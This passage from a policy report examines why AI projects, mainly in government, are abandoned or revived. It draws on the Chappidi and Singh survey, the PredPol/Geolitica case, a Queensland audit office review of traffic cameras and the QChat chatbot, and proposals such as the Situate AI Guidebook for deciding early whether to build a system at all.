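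The stage at which a project is abandoned also matters. An ordinary project can fail for lack of data long before it could harm anyone. Respondents said that only one of the 12 abandoned projects had reached deployment. It was a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, and it was one of the three projects with ethical concerns. Journalists usually hear about a system after its launch, when it may already have harmed people.

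Outsiders and insiders also see different reasons for abandoning a system. A reporter can discover that a system gave biased results, but not that its budget was cancelled. Chappidi and Singh cite Alpaca, a language model that Stanford researchers withdrew after critics complained that it spread misinformation. The university's public statement mentioned the cost of running it. Insiders know about budgets, but they may prefer to describe an embarrassing ethical problem as a technical one.

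Neither sample can therefore show how often ethical concerns stop AI systems in general. The survey also has only 17 cases. Even if they were a random sample, which they are not, the true share with ethical concerns could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 43%. But the survey does show that incident databases give a badly distorted picture of abandonment. So do Amsterdam's Smart Check and most other cases in this report, which are known because journalists or campaigners took an interest in them.

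Chappidi and Singh suggest using the ordinary reasons for abandoning a system to prevent harm. A manager unmoved by a privacy objection may listen to an estimate of what a lawsuit would cost. This could work well for expensive, risky projects, but it would fail for a harmful system that is cheap to run. Some respondents also reported that buying a tool from a vendor was cheaper or easier than building one. An organisation that abandons its own model for that reason may end up with the same ethical risk in a product it understands less well.

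### Building without deciding to build

Most survey respondents reported no specific process for deciding whether to go ahead with an AI project. One said the organisation needed "a centralized AI strategy". Chappidi and Singh also found very few guides to responsible AI that treat abandonment as an acceptable result. Most of the guides start after someone has decided to build the system, and then help the team make it fairer or easier to explain. Canada's questionnaire, which departments first complete at the start of the design phase, is a partial exception.

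Without an early decision, teams can spend months on a project that was never going to work. Four respondents had trouble obtaining *ground truth*, the correct answers a team needs to train a model or check its results. One team was looking for fraud among cryptocurrency users and needed to know which past users were fraudsters. It reached the model-retraining stage before it stopped. Another team stopped only when it evaluated its model and realised that its method "was not scientifically rigorous".

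A group trying to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuse stopped while still defining the problem, after recognising that reliable records of offending vessels would be hard to get. Chappidi and Singh contrast this with an algorithm for predicting criminality, whose developers could not measure what it was supposed to predict but abandoned it only after building it. In both projects, the developers could have asked at the start whether anyone could know the right answer.

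### Systems that come back

Abandonment is often temporary or local. The Californian company PredPol sold software that predicted where crimes would happen. Palo Alto and other cities dropped it, but Johnson and colleagues report that public records later revealed contracts with dozens of other US cities. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, PredPol renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of the prediction software.

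Chappidi and Singh describe three other ways an abandoned system can continue or return. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its software and kept the rest.

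Nobody has measured how often abandoned systems return to use. Chappidi and Singh removed 52 of 143 entries, some because the system came back and others because they were scams, faulty datasets or systems that never stopped. Known returns therefore make up at most 36% of the 143 entries. The true figure could be higher, because journalists may not notice when a system reappears under another name. The restart in Essex would also have kept that case out of the final 91, so the study provides little evidence about pauses.

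Bringing back an abandoned system can be reasonable if the reason for stopping has gone away. HireVue removed the feature that critics found most objectionable, and a system that was unsafe because of bad data may be safe with better data. The team that stopped its work on fishing vessels would try again if it had a close partnership with front-line organisations, which might supply the missing records. The team with the public assistance chatbot would try again with "better employee bandwidth", but more staff time could help fix a chatbot's ethical problems only if staff spent it on them.

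Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for reviving a project when they abandon it. This would be most useful when a system was stopped because of harm, since the people who remember the harm may have left by the time someone proposes the idea again. The record would not bind a vendor that sells the same product to another city, so that city would need to know why the first one stopped using it.

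### Whether anyone does the assessment

An assessment can stop a system only if someone carries it out, and outside checks on whether this happens are rare. One comes from Queensland, Australia, which in September 2024 began requiring its public bodies to assess the ethical risks of each AI system they use. A year later, the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) examined how the state's transport department was managing two AI systems.

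One system was a network of roadside cameras that uses AI to detect drivers using phones and people without seatbelts. In 2024 the AI made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million to human reviewers at the company that runs the cameras. The state's revenue office reviews possible offences again before issuing a fine. The other system was QChat, a chatbot for state employees. By June 2025, about 3,000 people in the department had used it in 72,000 recorded conversations.

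| | Traffic cameras | QChat |
|---|---|---|
| Full ethical risk assessment | None | None |
| What the department had assessed | Mainly privacy, with some attention to discrimination and accountability | Information security |
| Oversight | A board, named risk owners, weekly audits and quarterly reviews | No governance arrangements |
| Other gaps | No check of whether the oversight covered all ethical risks | Department did not use its dashboard to monitor staff; few staff took the training |

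The department had not done the assessments at launch because both systems were older than the state's policy. Their age does not explain why the assessments were still not done a year after the policy began. The state's guidance did nothing to prevent this delay and may have contributed to it, because it did not specify whether the standard risk assessment form applied to existing systems. Some public bodies also found the form too complex for low-risk tools.

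The auditors did not accept QChat's security review as a substitute for an ethical one. The security review would cover the risk of employees pasting confidential records into the chatbot, but it is much less suited to the risk of their relying on a wrong answer when making a decision about a member of the public. The department had not even carried out all of the review's recommendations, such as adopting an AI policy.

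The department also had no list of its AI systems, so it could not know how many other assessments were missing. The department responsible for the state's AI policy could not tell either, because its standard reporting on digital systems did not cover AI. By contrast, it already monitored cyber security across the whole government.

The audit covered two systems in one department, so it does not show how common such gaps are. It also does not show that either system was harming people. The cameras had two rounds of human review and fairly thorough oversight, which probably protect drivers better than a completed form would. QChat is more worrying because it lacked both the form and the oversight.

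The auditors made seven recommendations, and the departments agreed to all of those addressed to them. None called for suspending either system pending an assessment. That seems right for the cameras, given their other safeguards, but it meant the missing assessments had no immediate consequence. Under the US rules described earlier, an agency that lacks the required assessment for a high-impact system has to stop using it or obtain a waiver. According to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, the department planned to start using the state's assessment form by the end of 2025 and to build a central view of its AI systems over the following 12 months.

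### Two proposals for asking earlier

*The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024) offers public agencies a process for deciding whether to build or adopt a proposed AI tool. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues developed it over eight months with 32 people from four US agencies and three community groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates.

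The guidebook has 132 questions, with 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency would run the tool. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers. One question asks staff to imagine that the tool works perfectly and consider what new problems it would cause elsewhere.

In one example from the interviews, agency leaders asked their developers for a model to find fraud among people nobody suspected. The developers thought it would wrongly flag too many people and produce more referrals than anyone could investigate. Suppose an agency has 50,000 clients, of whom 1% commit fraud. A model that catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would produce 400 correct referrals and 2,475 wrong ones. A short meeting with an investigator to work through these numbers could end such a project before anyone writes code.

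The proposed process has four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses the topics and decides who should attend.
2. The group discusses a selection of questions and notes where its members disagree.
3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the tasks still to do and the main counter-arguments.
4. The agency publishes the report, invites comments and responds to them.

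The group does not have to agree. Kawakami and colleagues first planned to require consensus, but participants thought that was impractical. Recording the counter-arguments is a good substitute, because a reader can later check whether the agency dealt with them.

Unequal power within the agency is harder to address. One frontline worker wanted attendance to be compulsory so that busy or marginalised colleagues would not be left out. The worker also thought social workers might speak more freely if they met separately first and then presented their concerns in writing. The guidebook leaves such choices to the agency. It is also designed mainly for discussions among staff, although a third of the people who helped write it were community advocates. Members of the public can comment on the report, but only after the agency has formed a recommendation. The process does not oblige senior managers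 to follow a recommendation not to build.

*How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch, urges US state leaders to set up a consistent decision process that begins with whether to use AI at all. Ozer and Hirsch argue that too many officials accept claims about AI's benefits and go straight to how to introduce it. Because states have different laws and institutions, the memo offers several ways to adopt the process, along with methods for making sure that agencies follow it. A governor or legislature could require agencies to consider whether to use AI, which a voluntary guidebook cannot do.

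No trial results support either proposal. The four agencies that worked on the guidebook planned to explore it through pilots, but the project's web page, *Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), still labels it version 1 and a work in progress and lists no results. The memo draws on examples of what states have done rather than on a test of its own process.

The nearest thing to a trial is an Australian pilot. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which oversees the federal government's use of technology, tested a draft AI impact assessment in 21 agencies in late 2024. According to its *Context, data and rationale* page, it interviewed participants during and after the pilot and received surveys from 16 agencies. It used the answers to look for ways to streamline and clarify the form. This feedback can show whether officials find the form usable, but not whether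 it leads them to drop the right projects.

To test the guidebook's effect, several agencies could use it for a randomly chosen half of their new AI proposals and follow their usual process for the rest. Researchers could then count how many projects in each half stopped before anyone spent much money, and how many failed or caused harm after launch. They would also need to examine the rejected proposals, because rejecting every proposal would prevent all the failures but also lose the benefits of the good projects.
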